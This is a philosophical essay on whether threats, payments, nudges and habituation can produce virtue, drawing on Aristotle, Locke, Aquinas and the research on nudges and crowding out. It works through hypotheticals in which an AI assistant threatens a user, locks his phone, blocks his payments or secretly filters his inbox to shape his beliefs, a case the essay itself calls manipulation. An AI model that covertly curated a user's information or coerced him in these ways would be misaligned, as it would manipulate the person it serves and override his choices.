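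The threat of a bad review imposed nothing on Daniel, because it didn't bring about his answer. The quick check for imposition, which is whether the same method would have worked on a Daniel who didn't care, gives the wrong result here. The threat certainly would have worked on that Daniel, but this shows only that it could impose the outward conduct of honesty on somebody.

What matters is Daniel's reason for telling the truth, not only whether he would have told it anyway. He might have been about to mention the gearbox when he read the warning, and from then on thought only about the review. He would have spoken honestly without the threat, but he actually spoke from fear. His reason can be hard to know, even for him. An assistant that always kept a threat in place would make it harder still, because even a year of truthful answers would not show whether Daniel was honest.

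Payments can also be idle, or can help someone act without being the motive. If Daniel were broke, the assistant might lend him £200. The loan would make his gift to Ruth possible, but he could still give it because she needed it. Step 3 applies only to money that someone acts in order to get, so it doesn't apply to this loan.

A harder case for step 3 is an influence that works by showing someone a real reason. Suppose Daniel doesn't know that Ruth has lost her job. The assistant tells him that she has and that she is short on her rent, and he sends her £200 because she is in trouble. He would not have had this reason without the assistant, so in one sense the influence supplied it. But her trouble is what makes the gift good, so the reason isn't ulterior. Gardner's view gives the right result, because it doesn't matter who told Daniel.

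Even a good reason can be ulterior to a particular virtue. If the assistant had mentioned that the car buyer had small children, and Daniel had told her about the gearbox to keep them safe, he would have shown kindness rather than honesty. That is hardly a failing, but a designer who was trying to teach him honesty would have taught him kindness instead.

Just telling Daniel about Ruth is not an imposition as defined at the outset, because it relies on his grasp of the reasons for helping her. A critic might therefore object that the argument is true by definition, since the definition rules out anyone acting on the good reasons as the result of an imposition.

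This doesn't follow, because someone can use force to get a person to see a good reason. Imagine the assistant locks Daniel's phone until he reads Ruth's message to the end. He reads it only because he wants his phone back, but by the last line he understands how worried she is, and he sends her £200 for that reason. The lock would have made anyone read the message, however little they cared about her, so the assistant imposed the reading. Daniel had no ulterior motive for the gift. If the assistant also imposed the gift, by imposing the reading that led to it, then step 2 is false.

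### Waldron's objection and the filtered inbox

Jonas Proast raised this problem in Locke's lifetime. He accepted that force can't change a mind directly, but argued that it can help "indirectly, and at a distance", by making people consider arguments they would otherwise ignore and by preventing them from hearing or reading things that would mislead them. In his OUPblog essay *Why Shouldn't We Compel Them to Come In?*, Jolley (2017) compares this with Pascal's advice to people who want to believe but can't do so at will. Pascal recommended going to Mass and mixing with the faithful, because he thought faith was catching. A government could use the same idea to justify penalties for people who stay away from church.

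Waldron (1988), in *Locke, Toleration and the Rationality of Persecution*, restated Proast's objection for modern readers. He asks whether Locke's argument could dissuade anyone today from persecution, and finds it unconvincing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Waldron takes Locke to be arguing that persecution is irrational from the persecutor's own point of view, because force acts on the will and people can't change their beliefs at will. But a persecutor who controls what people read and hear can change their beliefs without acting on their will. Waldron adds that the argument gives no reason to stop to someone who persecutes for another purpose, such as keeping the peace. By the same reasoning, a designer who only wanted Ruth's rent paid could ignore the argument about virtue.

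Tate (2010), in *Locke, Rationality and Persecution*, objects that Waldron is badly wrong to think Locke sided with the persecutors' interests. Tate may be right about Locke, but the objection doesn't show that controlling what people read is ineffective.

An AI system that filters information could do what Proast had in mind without penalizing anyone. Suppose Daniel gets all his messages and news through the assistant. It puts Ruth's message at the top of his inbox and follows it with reports about evictions. It holds back an article about charity fraud and a long email from his brother, who thinks people should look after themselves. Everything Daniel reads is true. After a year he gives readily, and when a colleague asks him why, he says that people need the help, which is both true and his real reason for giving.

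No step in the argument rules this out. Daniel gives for the reason that makes giving good, not out of fear or hope of reward, and on Gardner's view it doesn't matter how he came to have that reason. If his gifts still fall short of virtue, something other than an ulterior motive must explain why.

Locke's defenders have offered several replies to Proast and Waldron, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes. Susan Mendus points out that a brainwashed person might sincerely profess beliefs that still don't count as genuine. But Daniel isn't brainwashed; he has read true reports and drawn a reasonable conclusion from them. Paul Bou-Habib thinks Locke's main concern was sincere inquiry, and that people who inquire only under duress aren't sincere. Daniel is under no duress, and he inquires sincerely into the material he has.

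Richard Vernon's reply is more useful. He argues that people want to hold the right beliefs for the right reasons, and so would not consent to a system in which irrelevant reasons might influence what they believe. Daniel's views about giving depend partly on which emails the assistant let through, and it chose those emails for their effect on him. If he found out, he would have good reason to reconsider his views, though he might still decide that he had been right about Ruth.

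Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom better explains what Daniel lacks. He has never had to tell a friend in trouble from a fraudster, because the assistant has kept all news of fraudsters away from him. His brother's email may be entirely mistaken, but answering it would have taught Daniel something about why he gives and where he would stop. The filter has left him with a good motive and poor judgement, which is at best what Aristotle calls natural virtue.

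Milton would recognize the problem, because he wrote against official control of what people could read. According to Cambridge University Library, he believed that people must form their own judgements to achieve virtue, and that only free debate can separate right ideas from wrong ones. His argument does not require Daniel to read everything, and the library warns that the freedoms Milton wanted were "partial and restricted".

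No assistant could show Daniel everything. If it hid forty shoe advertisements so that he noticed Ruth's message, it would help him see what mattered. An assistant that ranked material by its bearing on his decision would also show him the article about charity fraud, while one that ranked it by how much he gave afterwards would hide the article. Daniel would struggle to tell which ranking his assistant used, because he wouldn't see what it left out.

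Daniel's gift to Ruth may still be generous, or close to it, because she really is a friend in need and he can see that. The constitutive claim is therefore much less secure for filters than for threats. The assistant has manipulated Daniel, and he may be entitled to object, but what he does as a result is not necessarily all mere conformity.

### What is left of the argument

The first four steps do hold for threats and payments when the person acts because of them. Gardner himself agrees that nobody can coerce or pay another person into exhibiting a particular virtue, because the incentive supplies the wrong kind of reason. So the constitutive claim is true of the gift Daniel makes for £250 and of the truth he tells from fear of a bad review.

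He denies that this gives Fletcher his conclusion about the law. A law against deceiving buyers requires sellers to tell the truth, but not to do so out of honesty. A seller who obeys out of fear shows no virtue, but he does nothing immoral. The buyer's interest in knowing about the gearbox gives Daniel a reason to tell her, whether or not he cares about it, and it can also give a lawmaker a reason to threaten him. A designer could reason in the same way. Threatening Daniel to make him answer out of honesty would be self-defeating, but threatening him to make sure the buyer hears the truth would not.

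If "virtue" means character, step 5 does not follow from the premises, because it then amounts to the causal claim. To support that claim, the argument would need another premise, about how threats and payments affect people in the long run.

Locke may have had such a premise. *Lockean toleration and the victim's perspective* argues, against Waldron, that Locke's case depends on how badly the victims of persecution react to it, and not on a strict division between the will and the understanding. This psychological claim could be true of most victims and false of others. Cavedon (2026), in *Iran Learns Locke the Hard Way*, discusses two recent books that treat Iran as evidence for Locke's prediction that coerced belief leads to hypocrisy and resentment. But Iran is only one country, and its government has imposed penalties far harsher than a bad review, so we can't infer from its history how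 Daniel would react. He might resent the assistant and lie to the next buyer, or he might find that telling her the truth was easier than he had expected and need no warning the next time.

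## How law, parents and teachers form character

Aristotle thought that outside pressure could make people good, and that most people would not become good without it. He says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (Book II, chapter 1) that lawgivers make citizens good by forming habits in them, that every lawgiver wants to do this, and that success at it distinguishes a good constitution from a bad one. This is the most serious objection to the claim that outside pressure cannot cause virtue, because Aristotle's own account of virtuous action makes imposed virtue seem impossible.

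Family life supports his view. Almost every generous adult had a parent who made them share as a child. If early pressure always prevented later virtue, hardly anyone could be virtuous, a conclusion most defenders of the causal claim do not want to draw.

Aristotle starts from the fact that nobody has the virtues by nature. Throwing a stone upwards ten thousand times won't teach it to rise, but people can learn to act against their first inclinations. People have sight before they use it, whereas they acquire virtues, like crafts, by practising. In *Habit, Choice, and Action*, Masi (2025) takes him to mean that nature is neither sufficient for virtue nor the most important factor in it. But practice can also make people worse, as it may have done with Daniel, who has practised keeping his money for years. Playing the lyre produces bad lyre players as well as good ones, which is why learners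 need a teacher.

### Law for the whole of life

In the last chapter of the *Ethics*, Aristotle explains why the teacher can't rely on arguments. If arguments could make people good, he says, they would have earned great rewards. They do encourage young people who already love what is noble. But most people avoid bad actions only because they fear punishment, and they don't know what is noble because they have never experienced it. Habit has to prepare the student's soul first, as a farmer prepares the earth for seed. Aristotle therefore wants law to regulate how children are raised, since a temperate life stops being painful once they are used to it.

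Aristotle thinks adults need law too, because they must keep practising what they learned as children and because "most people obey necessity rather than argument". This remark shows how much he expected from law, but it also casts doubt on whether law can make people virtuous. If most adults still need penalties after a lifetime under good laws, the laws have made them conform without making them virtuous.

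Aristotle compares punishment to medical treatment, which works through opposites, so a person who does wrong for pleasure receives pain. He also reports the view that pain corrects a bad person "like a beast of burden", but obeying its driver does not make an animal virtuous. The chapter therefore counts against the claim that outside influence never leads to virtue, but it gives little reason to hope that penalties alone will reform an adult.

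Lee (2021), in *What Aristotle Learned from Plato about Justice and Laws*, argues that the laws Aristotle expects to instil virtue are the social, moral and political institutions and practices that make up a way of life. A modern statute against fraud does much less to form character, and the people it governs may never have read it. A school where older children look after younger ones would be closer to what Aristotle had in mind.

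### How habituation works

Habituation is the forming of character by repeated practice, usually under the guidance of others. Daniel's brother believes people should look after themselves, but he still wants his three-year-old daughter, Nora, to share. One afternoon she has a packet of biscuits and her friend Sam has none, so her father breaks his own biscuit in half and gives Sam a piece. The next day he tells Nora to do the same. She does what a generous child would do, but mainly because her father is holding the packet, so she isn't acting out of generosity.

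In *Habituation into Virtue and the Alleged Paradox of Moral Education*, Vigani describes how parents teach children to say "please" and "thank you". They first set an example, often before the child can talk. Then they correct her by repeating her request with the missing word and having her copy it. Later they only ask "What do you say?", and later still they clear their throats or raise an eyebrow. Eventually the child says the word before they can prompt her. Parents can teach sharing in much the same way.

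A prompt leaves more to the child than a correction does, because she has to work out for herself what she has forgotten. If Nora's father asks, "Has Sam got one?", she has to look at Sam to answer.

As Nora comes to expect this of herself, she can feel ashamed when she fails. Vigani notes that children can feel shame by about age three. Nora might finish the packet, see Sam watching her, and go red without anyone telling her off. Praise matters too, and Vigani thinks it can be very slight, such as a wink or a remark on the way home, which lets the child know she did well without making a show of it.

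Next, Nora has to begin enjoying what she does. In *Aristotle on Learning to be Good*, Burnyeat (1980) argues that this enjoyment is how practice leads to knowledge. He uses Aristotle's distinction between "the that", which is knowing that a particular action is noble or just, and "the because", which is understanding why. Nora's father can tell her that sharing is fair, and she may believe him. But on Burnyeat's account, she hasn't learned it for herself until she values sharing because it is fair, and therefore enjoys it. Smith (1988) emphasises Burnyeat's view that a good upbringing gives a child a kind of knowledge as well as habits.

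Vigani finds some support for the importance of pleasure in the work of the psychologist Wendy Wood. Wood says the rewards that build habits best are often part of the activity itself, such as the pleasure of reading a story to one's children and seeing them enjoy it.

Nora still needs to understand why sharing is good. She may be happy to share but not know what to do when Sam is allergic to nuts, or when a bigger boy demands the whole packet. Burnyeat points out that, for Aristotle, no neat set of rules covers such cases. The learner has to form a general attitude from many particular ones, and explanations help once she has some experience for them to explain. When she can work out what to do in unfamiliar situations, she has begun to develop practical wisdom.

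Her father can then stop prompting her. If she gives Sam half her biscuits because he has none, with nobody else in the room, she is acting for the reason her father had in mind when he first made her share.

### Pleasure, pain and reason

Howard Curzer, another interpreter of Aristotle, doubts that learners enjoy acting well. People who are too fond of money don't like giving away the right amount, and doing it repeatedly may not change that. Aristotle says painful things stop being painful once people get used to them, but this doesn't mean they become pleasant. Even virtuous people don't enjoy everything they do. A brave soldier, for example, gets no pleasure from his wounds. Burnyeat's account also seems circular, because Nora has to learn to value sharing by enjoying it, but she can enjoy it in the right way only if she already values it.

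Curzer thinks pain drives moral progress instead. At first people behave well because they fear punishment. Some then internalise the punishment and feel shame, and later they regret acting badly and so form better habits. If he is right, a threat could be the first stage of becoming honest, and the assistant's warning about a bad review might eventually do Daniel some good.

Vigani replies that Curzer confuses being motivated by punishment with being motivated by shame. Punishment motivates people from outside, whereas a learner who feels shame has begun to hold herself to a standard. Young children also tend to imitate the people who look after them, so parents need threats less than Curzer suggests. Vigani adds that a child who can feel shame can also take pride in behaving well. Aristotle gives pride no comparable role, but the philosopher Jessica Moss thinks this is mainly because every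 Greek word he had for it suggested excessive pride.

Neither pride nor enjoyment can be Nora's reason for sharing, though, because either would be an ulterior motive.

Broadie (1991), in *Ethics with Aristotle*, suggests a way out of the circle. She thinks doing things we don't feel like doing may be the only way to learn from scratch that something can be worth doing without being immediately pleasant. So Nora doesn't have to enjoy sharing the first time. She only has to notice something she would have missed by keeping the biscuits, such as how pleased Sam is.

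Richard Sorabji gives reason a larger part. On his reading, a learner has to assess the situation and see what it requires, and habituation trains her to like doing it. This seems right, and it explains why drilling children is a poor way to form their character. If Nora's father always told her to give Sam exactly two biscuits, she would have nothing to assess.

### Peters's paradox of moral education

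Nora's parents chose her habits before she could judge them. If they had taught her to grab, grabbing might now seem as natural to her. The philosopher of education R. S. Peters called this puzzle the paradox of moral education. In *Reason and Habit* (1974), he considered how children can "enter the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition". Harðarson (2021), in *The Paradox of Moral Education and Locke’s Second Perfection*, says this isn't strictly a paradox but is a real difficulty for Aristotelians, because Aristotle never explained in detail how people trained by others come to think for themselves.

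Vigani thinks the puzzle depends on the false idea that habituation is a mindless drill that ends before teaching begins. Curzer separates habituation from teaching by taking Aristotle's farming comparison strictly, since farmers finish preparing the earth before they sow. But Aristotle wants habituation to continue in adulthood, so it must overlap with teaching. And if habituation were only a drill, learners would need enforcers rather than teachers.

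Vigani compares habituation with training in sport. An expert cricket batter can tell roughly where the ball will bounce from the bowler's stride and release. Baseball players at Duke University practise by watching pitches in virtual reality and calling each one a ball or a strike. After each correct call, the simulation stops the next pitch earlier, so the players learn to pick up the relevant cues sooner. They are forming habits of attention, which improve their judgement. In the same way, Nora can get into the habit of noticing who has nothing to eat.

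A batter who misjudges a ball finds out almost immediately, but a child whose parents teach her to notice hungry friends and ignore hungry strangers may never find out that anything is wrong. Training can therefore sharpen people's judgement while leaving them unable to question what they learned.

Harðarson finds a better answer in Locke's writings on education and free will. Locke thought people usually act on whatever makes them most uneasy at the time. A drunkard may know he is ruining his health and still go to the tavern at his usual hour, because he misses the drink and the company. But people can also suspend a desire long enough to examine it, and their conclusion can create a new uneasiness that moves them to act differently. Because this takes practice, Locke wanted children to get used to following other people's reason so that they could later follow their own.

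Locke's methods sound surprisingly illiberal for a man who denied that force could produce true religion. He tells parents to instil a love of praise "by all Arts imaginable". But he doesn't think a child who acts out of love of praise is already virtuous, and describes that love as a stock onto which parents can later graft the true principles of morality. Harðarson grants that some people never get that far, and merely adjust their behaviour to norms they have never thought about.

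On Locke's account, parents mainly pass on the habit of stopping to think, which a child can later apply to everything else they taught her. Nora might decide at fifteen that her father is wrong about people looking after themselves. She didn't choose the training that let her do this, but it is hard to see why she would need to have. As Gardner argued about motives, a reason is no worse for having come from someone else.

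This explains how habit can lead to independent reason, but not how often it does. Vigani doesn't claim that most parents teach manners the way she describes, or that they are consistent enough to succeed.

### Aquinas on fear and willingness

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, held that law can lead people to virtue even though it cannot command them to act as virtuous people do. In the *Summa Theologiae* (I-II, question 95, article 1), he writes that well-disposed young people need only their parents' advice. Others are prone to vice and don't listen to advice, so the law has to restrain them by force and fear. This at least makes them leave others in peace. It may also get them used to behaving well, until they do willingly what they once did from fear, and so become virtuous.

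In question 100, article 9, Aquinas asks whether the law commands the virtuous manner of acting as well as the act. He answers with Aristotle's three conditions for acting virtuously. Human law takes account of what people know, since it can excuse someone who acts in ignorance. It does not judge their inner choices, so it doesn't punish a man who wants to kill someone but never does, though Aquinas thinks God's law condemns him. Neither law requires a settled character. A son who honours his parents but does not yet have a firm disposition to do so breaks no commandment. Aquinas says the lawgiver aims at virtue but commands only the acts that lead to it.

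The designer of Daniel's assistant could likewise threaten him into telling car buyers the truth, in the hope that honesty will follow.

Whether this hope is reasonable depends on how fear turns into willingness, and Aquinas says only that people become used to acting well. Getting used to telling the truth could remove an obstacle to honesty. If Daniel has always thought that mentioning the gearbox would ruin the sale, and he discovers that the buyer only wants £100 off, he has less reason to lie to the next one. But people can also lose the fear without gaining a better motive, as some did who first wore seat belts to avoid a fine and now put them on without thinking. Daniel will become honest only if something besides the penalty shows him why he owes buyers the truth.

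### Bringing up a child with an AI system

Nora's father could show her why sharing mattered because he was part of her life. Vigani says that when parents teach manners by example, a child learns how members of her community act and wants to act as one of them. An AI assistant wouldn't go hungry if Nora kept all the biscuits, so she couldn't learn from it what it is like to share with someone who would. It could ask her whether Sam had one, but she could share with Sam only if Sam were there. An assistant might help parents with habituation, but a child who spent most of her time with it would have few chances to practise generosity.

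The assistant could set a good example in some respects. Vigani says that teaching a child manners demands a high level of consistency, and an assistant could say "thank you" every time, even at six in the morning. It could also admit its mistakes, which would show Nora what honest people do. It would be a worse example of generosity, because it has nothing of its own to give up. But it could tell her stories about generous people, and Aristotle includes storytelling in the education of children under five.

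Nora would probably accept the assistant's authority. Aristotle says that children naturally love their father and are disposed to obey him, and that the benefits he gives them strengthen his influence. A child might similarly come to trust an assistant that helped her every day. This would make her easier to teach, but also easier to mislead, because a learner who takes things on trust can't yet tell which are true. Her father might be wrong too, but she also has a mother, a teacher and an uncle who can disagree with him.

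On the other hand, an assistant could pay close attention to Nora. Aristotle thinks individual teaching has an advantage over group teaching, and gives the example of a boxing instructor who doesn't teach all his pupils the same style. After a year, the assistant might know that she shares food easily but can't bear to lend her toys.

The assistant could also plan to make itself unnecessary, perhaps better than a parent could. Each time Nora shared without a reminder, it could wait longer before giving the next one, as the baseball simulation shows players less of each pitch. But it couldn't tell from counting biscuits whether she shared for Sam's sake or to please the assistant. And if the company behind it earned money from daily use, the company would have a reason to continue the reminders. Some parents also find it hard to stop reminding their children, but the children eventually leave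 home.

### Habituating an adult

Daniel is harder to change than Nora because he already has settled habits. Aristotle thinks it is difficult, if not impossible, to remove such traits by argument. Daniel can also reason for himself, which in Locke's view ends other people's right to direct him. Harðarson stresses that Locke gave parents authority over their children but did not think anyone could decide for other adults what to believe or do. Even if someone had the right to compel Daniel, compulsion might not make him generous.

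One difficulty is resentment. Aristotle observes that people hate individuals who oppose their impulses, even rightly, but don't find the law burdensome when it requires what is good. An assistant that blocks only Daniel's payments is more like such an individual than a law. It lacks a law's public standing, and he has no reason to love it as he might love a father.

A person would be more likely to accept an AI system's guidance if he had asked for it and could end it, as he could with a personal trainer. But someone who asks for help in becoming generous must already care about generosity to some extent. Burnyeat similarly thinks Aristotle's lectures were meant for people who already wanted to be virtuous and needed to understand better what to do and why. Such guidance would therefore work best for people who already cared about virtue, although they would need it least.

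An assistant can't share Daniel's life as a family does, but it can introduce him to people who might. The preset donation to the hardship fund helped him only because it led him to the families who relied on it. The volunteers there, who were giving up their evenings, could also set him an example. An assistant could deliberately introduce him to such people by telling him when the fund needed help, and leave the rest to them.

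It is less obvious that guidance for adults has to end, because Aristotle wants laws to cover the whole of life. But a law can stay in force after a person has stopped needing it as a reason to act well. Similarly, the assistant could keep sending him reminders to give, provided he no longer depended on them. While the reminders continued, though, it would be unclear whether he did. If the assistant stopped them in September and he had given nothing by Christmas, that would show he still needed them.

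Locke's account of suspending desire suggests a gentler kind of pressure. When Daniel starts to type an excuse to Ruth, the assistant could hold his reply for ten minutes. The delay wouldn't give him an ulterior motive for helping her, and he could still send the excuse afterwards. But if the assistant held every reply, Daniel would never have to stop himself. For him to form the habit of pausing, the assistant would eventually have to let him send some replies immediately, including a few he would regret.

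## Nudges and rewards: what they do to behaviour and motive

The causal claim, that outside influence cannot lead to virtue later, depends on how people react to being influenced. Economists and psychologists have studied this for decades, mostly with nudges and rewards. Few of their experiments were designed to measure character, but some recorded what people did after the influence stopped.

### How a preset donation works

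January's £50 left Daniel's account because he did nothing. *The Ethics of Nudge* (Bovens, 2008) sorts nudges by the behaviour they are meant to correct, and its list suggests several reasons for doing nothing. People may not know which option would serve their goals. They may mean to act but never get round to it, or be too weak-willed. They may find the subject unpleasant to think about, as many do with organ donation. In all these cases the nudge moves people towards something they already want. Bovens adds two cases in which it doesn't. In one, people believe they are exceptions to a general pattern of regret. In the other, their choice would benefit only others, as with someone who sees no benefit at all in giving to charity.

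Daniel may have been meaning to support the hardship fund since the autumn and never filled in the form, in which case the preset did what he intended. Or he may have had no wish to support it, and the preset worked only because he didn't look.

Bovens thinks a nudge can bypass choice even when it leads people to an outcome they want, because what moves them is not a reason for the action. Students in a cafeteria tend to take whatever comes first in the line, but coming first doesn't make a carrot better for them. Likewise, the fund is no more deserving because somebody has already ticked the box. He applies this even to people who nudge themselves. A dieter who moves the carrots to the front of the fridge decides freely when he arranges the shelves, but later he takes a carrot because it is in front.

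That view is strict, given that Daniel set up the donation himself. Ivanković and Kudlek (2025), in *Nudges, norms and moral progress*, are more lenient. They imagine a person who believes she should do more about poverty and binds herself to a nudge that helps her do it. They call this "distant compliance", because she still responds to the moral reason even if she isn't thinking about it each time she acts. The lenient view seems right for the first few months. If Daniel set up the payment six years ago and has since forgotten the fund exists, setting it up was generous, but it is hard to see any generosity in this month's payment.

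### Nudges meant to build character

Some philosophers think nudges can do more than change behaviour. Niker (2018), in *Policy-led Virtue Cultivation*, distinguishes "automatic-behavioural" nudges from "discernment-developing" ones. She argues that only the second kind can help cultivate virtue, because it educates people's practical reason, which they need for all the other virtues. She takes no position on whether a liberal state should try to do this.

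The preset donation is automatic-behavioural because it works without Daniel discerning anything. The closest alternative is what Iyer (2017), in *Nudging Virtue*, calls active choosing, which requires people to pick an option instead of relying on a default. On payday the assistant could ask Daniel whether he wants to give anything this month, and to whom, and then wait for his answer. He could decline quickly, and he would know about any donation he made. Iyer classes active choosing as an educative nudge and default rules as non-educative.

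Hortal (2024), in *Thriving by Design*, proposes "virtue nudges", which must make it easier to act virtuously, affect people's habits, and encourage them to deliberate. Cooling-off periods and pledges to oneself are nudges that involve deliberation. Hortal argues that mandates can't make people virtuous because they remove the freedom to choose, which nudges preserve. But he goes too far when he writes that nudged people "always express their intention". Daniel hadn't opened the message in January, so he expressed no intention.

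*In Defence of Nudging from a Virtue Ethics Perspective* (Bansal and Varghese, 2025) concedes that someone who becomes an organ donor by default, without knowing it, may do nothing of moral worth by Aristotle's standards. It also accepts that a habit counts as a virtue only if it is stable in different circumstances and the person endorses it on reflection. The nudges it defends therefore include moments for reflection, such as a prompt asking people to justify their choice.

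One of Bansal and Varghese's examples shows how easily this requirement is overlooked. Some shops ask customers to round up the bill to the nearest dollar for charity, and Bansal and Varghese think this gives people practice in generosity. But the customer gives less than a dollar to a cause the shop has picked, and could do so for years without thinking about who needs help. The research they cite found that rounding up makes giving feel less painful. A generous person doesn't find giving painful either, but the reason is what he cares about, not how small the sum is.

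Ivanković and Kudlek set a lower standard, on which a nudge need only be compatible with moral progress. They hold that it is if it improves behaviour without making people's moral reasoning or beliefs worse. To do that, it should be easy to resist, shouldn't hide the moral reasons for acting, and should save people mental effort. They are more confident about social nudges, which point out what other people are doing, than about changes to the setting that nobody notices. A hotel guest who reads that other guests reuse their towels can easily work out why it matters, but someone who never notices that the street lighting has changed can't work out that it is supposed to make him less aggressive.

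A nudge could meet this standard for the whole of Daniel's life and leave him as stingy as he was before. Two other arguments that Ivanković and Kudlek discuss matter more for a claim about character. Bart Engelen and Thomas Nys hold that people can learn from success as well as from mistakes, because having done the right thing, for whatever reason, can help them understand why it was right. Lily Frank also thinks nudges can train people in virtue, but she values them partly for "moral offloading", in which a nudge spares a person some moral thinking and leaves him fresher for harder cases. These benefits are difficult to combine, because if the preset saves Daniel from thinking about who needs money, he also misses what that thinking would have taught him.

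### Bovens's worry about the long run

Bovens's main worry is that repeated nudging might work at first and then require more and more nudging to keep its effect. He illustrates this with the folk singer Karen Dalton, who said she sang softly because she wanted people to listen. A teacher who raises her voice gets attention today, but she may have to shout louder every week. Bovens calls the possible result of repeated nudging "infantilisation", meaning that people take less responsibility for their own welfare. They might also lose the chance to acquire self-command, which Adam Smith thought people learned best from adversity.

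He doesn't claim that this happens. Nudged people may instead get used to the better option, come to like it, or start to see themselves as the kind of person who chooses it. He thinks the question is empirical but hard to answer by comparing countries. If citizens were less responsible where governments nudged more, the nudging might have made them less responsible, or governments might have nudged more because their citizens were already irresponsible.

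The tests he gives for a genuine change of preference are easier to use. In the fable, a fox gives up on grapes he can't reach. If he still likes every other fruit, his new indifference to these grapes doesn't fit his other preferences. If he starts eating grapes again once somebody lowers the vine, the change was too short-lived to count. Agreeing to save more because the form arrived at a well-chosen moment does not make a man frugal.

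For character, these become tests of persistence and transfer. If Daniel is generous, he should keep giving after the assistant stops, and he should give his time and help his colleagues as well as contribute to the hardship fund. He should also give when he believes nobody will find out, because someone who gives only in front of others is giving because they are watching. Failing any of these tests is strong evidence that he isn't generous, but passing them is weaker evidence that he is, because conduct can last for reasons unrelated to character.

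### How large the effects are, and how long they last

Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled earlier studies and found a small to medium average effect. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) reports that the analysis covered 447 effects from 212 publications, and that nudged groups behaved, on average, 0.43 standard deviations better than groups without the nudge.

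Mertens and colleagues also reported moderate publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null results. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, thought the bias was severe. They reanalysed the data by averaging several statistical models of the bias, giving more weight to those that predicted the data best. The overall effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. For prosocial behaviour, which is closest to generosity, it fell from 0.32 to zero. The prosocial data were about twelve times more probable if there was no average effect than if there was one.

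The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. For nudges as a whole, the corrected data were about equally consistent with an effect and with no effect. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimated effect of prosocial nudges was 0.05 and the evidence became indecisive. Effects also varied widely in almost every area, so some nudges may work well even if the average one does not. The research-methods blog Data Colada criticises the practice of averaging such studies and regards the work of Mertens and colleagues as typical of its problems. An average taken over pension forms, hotel towels and cafeteria lines reveals little about the effect of a preset donation.

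*Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* describes how Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos obtained the records of 126 trials, covering 23 million people, from two organisations that run nudges for public bodies. The nudges raised take-up of the desired option by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. An effect of 1.4 points is worth having across a city, but it would rarely make a noticeable difference to one person. However, none of these trials involved an AI assistant that could nudge the same person every day and learn from their reactions.

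These figures are a problem for Ivanković and Kudlek, whose first condition is that the nudge improves behaviour. They say nudges promote morally desirable behaviour "quite effectively" and cite Mertens and colleagues.

Attempts to nudge people into honesty have done no better. Hortal reports a field experiment with 5,704 participants at a Nordic insurance company. Asking customers to sign a statement, telling them what other people do, and appealing to solidarity each failed to significantly reduce the signs of fraud in their claims. In another study he describes, messages encouraging honesty had no effect, and some participants conveniently misremembered them. Ivanković and Kudlek list signing a tax form before filling it in as an example of a moral nudge. The best-known experiment on signing first, which Lisa Shu and colleagues published in 2012, was retracted in 2021 because one of its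 datasets appeared to be fabricated. The original authors had already failed to reproduce the effect.

According to a review in *Emotion Beyond Bias*, nudges work whether or not people know about them, but they work better when a person already wanted the option. The first finding counts against Bovens's view that these techniques work best when people are unaware of them, and it suggests that the assistant could tell Daniel about the preset without making it much less effective. The second suggests that the preset would have the most effect if Daniel already meant to give.

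The best evidence on what happens after a nudge ends comes from a study of American households that regularly received letters comparing their energy use with their neighbours' (Hunt Allcott and Todd Rogers, *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, 2014). At first the households cut back when a letter arrived and then slipped, but they slipped back less as the letters continued. When the letters stopped after two years, the saving faded by only 10 to 20 per cent a year, which suggests that people had formed a habit.

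Alec Brandon and colleagues, in *Do the Effects of Social Nudges Persist?* (2017), found a less flattering explanation for part of it. They used 38 of these experiments and looked at homes after the family that received the letters had moved out. Between 35 and 55 per cent of the saving remained, most likely because the family had bought more efficient equipment and left it behind. Conduct can therefore outlast a nudge without anybody's character having changed. Similarly, if Daniel's bank keeps sending £50 a month after the assistant has gone, that doesn't show that Daniel has become more virtuous.

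Most nudges don't have lasting effects. In *Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science* (2021), Katherine Milkman and colleagues tested 54 four-week programmes of reminders and small rewards on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. Forty-five per cent of the programmes increased weekly visits while they ran, but only 8 per cent had a measurable effect afterwards.

### Rewards and crowding out

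A preset might leave Daniel's motives as they were, but the offer of £250 could make them worse. This worry applies mostly to rewards. Economists call it crowding out when an outside incentive weakens a person's own motive for an action.

Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett tested this in 1973 with 51 nursery-school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of the children a certificate with a ribbon for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. A week or two later, they put the pens out in the classroom again and watched through a one-way mirror. The children who had drawn for a promised certificate spent about 9 per cent of their time drawing. Both other groups spent about twice as long, so the children seem to have lost interest because they had drawn in order to get a reward, not because they had received one.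 The same distinction applies to Daniel, between a loan that makes his gift possible and a payment that is his reason for giving.

Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan (1999) pooled 128 experiments in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*. In the usual design, the researcher stops the reward, leaves the participant alone with the task and some other things to do, and secretly times how long they continue the task. People who had expected a reward continued for less time than people who had not. The drop was 0.40 standard deviations when the reward was for taking part, 0.36 for finishing, and 0.28 for doing well. Unexpected rewards made no difference. Rewards such as money and prizes tended to reduce motivation more in children than in university students.

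Judy Cameron, Katherine Banko and David Pierce disputed this view in a 2001 review of 145 experiments, which they subtitled *The Myth Continues*. They found that rewards increased people's later interest in dull tasks. Rewards could reduce interest in tasks that were already interesting, mainly when people expected a prize that depended little on how well they performed. The two camps argued bitterly for years, but both found that promising people a prize merely for doing something they already enjoy tends to make them do less of it later. They disagreed mostly about how often this matters in ordinary life.

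If both are right about that, payment is most dangerous for people who are already generous. Nora, who has begun to enjoy sharing, has more to lose than the stingy Daniel, who has little concern for Ruth to crowd out. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2008) gave some 20-month-olds a toy each time they helped an adult pick up something he had dropped. When the toys stopped, these children helped less often than children who had received nothing. Praise did not have this effect. The study was small, but it tested helping, whereas most experiments in the larger reviews used puzzles and games.

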